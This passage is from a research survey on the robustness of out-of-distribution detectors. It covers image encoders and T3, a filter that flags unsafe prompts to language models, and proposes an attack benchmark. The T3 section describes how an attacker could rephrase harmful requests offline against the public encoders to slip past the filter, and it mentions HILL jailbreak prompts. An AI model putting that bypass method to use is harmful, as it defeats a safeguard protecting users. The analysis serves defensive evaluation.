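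In a broader test by Mirzaei and Mathis, AROS, the detector that pulls attacked features back towards stable points, kept its AUROC under PGD above 71% on all six adversarially trained encoders. This is the best evidence so far that a defended detector can work on several robust encoders after refitting.

However, clean AUROC did not predict which of the six encoders would be most robust. The rank correlation between clean and attacked AUROC was −0.09, though six is a small sample. The encoder with the highest clean AUROC was the least robust.

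### Sentence encoders and unsafe prompts

The same question applies to text encoders. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) treats filtering unsafe prompts to a language model as OOD detection. Its detector, T3, learns only from safe prompts and flags prompts that are unlike them. T3 combines three frozen sentence encoders: Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2.

In each encoder's feature space, T3 draws a ball around every safe reference prompt, reaching as far as its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other reference prompts. It also draws a ball around every test prompt, reaching as far as its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other test prompts. It then computes four numbers for each test prompt:

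- Precision records whether any reference ball contains the prompt.
- Density counts the reference balls that contain it, divided by $k$ times the number of reference prompts.
- Recall is the share of reference prompts inside the test prompt's own ball.
- Coverage records whether that ball contains any reference prompt at all.

The three encoders together give twelve numbers for each prompt. A Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine (SVM) is fitted to the numbers from safe prompts, then turns a new prompt's numbers into an OOD score.

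Ganguly and colleagues say that T3 still performs well with other sentence encoders, but they give no figures for that claim. They do report results with larger embedding models, mainly to show that better features aren't enough to make rival detectors work well. The table gives results for the SVM version of T3 on four collections of toxic or hateful text.

| Dataset | Three small encoders, AUROC | Three small encoders, FPR95 | 4-billion-parameter model, AUROC | 4-billion-parameter model, FPR95 | 8-billion-parameter model, AUROC | 8-billion-parameter model, FPR95 |
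|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 96.8% | 17.2% | 88.1% | 39.6% | 92.1% | 35.1% |
| Davidson | 99.1% | 3.5% | 93.3% | 22.7% | 93.9% | 17.9% |
| OffensEval | 99.4% | 2.0% | 89.1% | 41.1% | 90.1% | 39.8% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 96.8% | 16.7% | 88.0% | 40.5% | 90.2% | 38.5% |

(Ganguly and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of unsafe ones. Their figures fit the usual definition better. In one test with 600 unsafe and 1,500 safe prompts, for example, the reported 22.17% is exactly 133 of the 600 but not a whole number of the 1,500.)

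T3 still beats the other OOD detectors with the larger models, but on OffensEval it misses about 40% of the offensive texts instead of 2%. It is unclear whether the larger model replaced all three encoders or only one. If it replaced all three, T3 may have lost the benefit of combining different encoders. Either way, the results don't support the idea that T3 works well with any good sentence encoder.

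Recall and coverage also depend on which other prompts are in the test batch. Suppose an unsafe prompt lies 0.5 from the nearest safe reference prompt. In a benchmark full of similar unsafe prompts, its $k$-th nearest test prompt might be only 0.3 away, so its ball contains no reference prompt and it looks atypical. Among ordinary requests, its $k$-th nearest test prompt might be 0.8 away, so its ball contains a safe reference prompt and it looks more normal, even though its features haven't changed.

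T3's detection performance depends mostly on recall and coverage. FPR95 is at most 4% with those two alone, compared with 20–35% with precision and density alone. T3 could therefore do worse in real use than on benchmarks. Ganguly and colleagues built it into vLLM, a system for running language models, where it slowed text generation by 6% or less, but that test did not measure detection.

They also didn't optimise any prompts against T3. Their jailbreak tests use fixed lists of prompts, most of which T3's developers did not help write. The most demanding list has 46 prompts from HILL, a method that disguises harmful requests as innocent questions from a learner. T3 reaches an AUROC of 98% on them. But HILL is designed to get answers from a language model, so this resembles testing an image detector with attacks designed to change the classifier's label.

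An attacker who knew about T3 could rephrase a request many times and keep the versions that look more typical but still get a harmful answer. All three encoders are public, so the attacker could compare each version with a collection of ordinary prompts offline. Fooling three encoders at once should be harder than fooling one, but it may not take much searching, since the SVM version of T3 has AUROCs of only 60.8% on BeaverTails and 58.0% on XSTest even without such a search.

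### The tests that exist and the one that is missing

The table compares what researchers varied, refitted and attacked. The last column is not a ranking, because the data, budgets and attacks differ.

| Method | Encoders tested | Refitted for each encoder | Attack | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 post-hoc detectors | 56 ResNet-50s, four ViT-B/16s | statistics and settings | none | not measured |
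| ZARND (k-NN) | ordinary and robust ResNet-18 | stored features | 100-step PGD on the score, 4/255, both directions | CIFAR-10 classes: 0.0% ordinary, 62.4% robust |
| AROS | six robust encoders, one ordinary | Gaussians, fake features and head | PGD on the score, 8/255, both directions | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100: 71.6–80.1% robust, 56.7% ordinary |
| ROSS with fDBD | ResNet-18; ImageNet without attack | threshold | 40-step PGD on the score without noise, 8/255, one direction at a time | 59% on CIFAR-10, 43–45% on CIFAR-100 |
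| PatchShift and FeaturePurifier | DINOv2 small, base and large | patch memory, substitute score and purifier | 20-step PGD on the substitute score, 8/255, both directions | MVTec-AD: 76.2%, 68.0%, 69.8% |
| T3 | three sentence encoders together; larger embedding models | reference features and density model | fixed prompts, not optimised against T3 | not measured |

None of these studies tests several detectors on each of several encoder families under adaptive attack. Mirzaei and colleagues come closest, testing k-NN and a Gaussian mixture on both an ordinary and a robust encoder, but both encoders are ResNet-18s. The clean benchmark tests several detectors across encoder families but includes no attacks. AROS was tested under adaptive attack on a range of encoders, but it is a single detector.

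A suitable experiment could use six frozen encoders: ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, plus the public CLIP and DINOv2 models. Researchers would fit six detectors to each encoder, such as k-NN, Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis, energy with a trained linear classifier, ROSS and a feature purifier. They would run every detector once with settings chosen on a single development encoder and once with settings chosen separately for each encoder. The difference in performance would show how much a detector depends on retuning when it moves to a new encoder.

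The attack should follow the gradient of the complete OOD score, including any noise or purifier, and should be tested on ID images alone, OOD images alone, and both together. It should change the image at the size the encoder receives, not at its smaller original size. Researchers should also try an attack that matches the features of a normal image and a query attack that needs no gradients, then keep the result that most harms detection for each image. Testing budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 would help distinguish detectors that all fail at the largest budget.

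The experiment would be practical to run. With 2,000 images and 100 gradient steps, one attack on all 36 combinations takes 7.2 million forward and backward passes, or 20 hours on one graphics card at 100 passes a second. ROSS would take far longer because it averages over many noisy copies.

An analysis of variance like the one for clean images could then show how much robust AUROC depends on the pairing of detector and encoder. If the pairing mattered little, a good result on one encoder would be a reasonable guide to the next, but if it mattered as much as on clean images, developers would have to test every new pairing under attack before relying on it.
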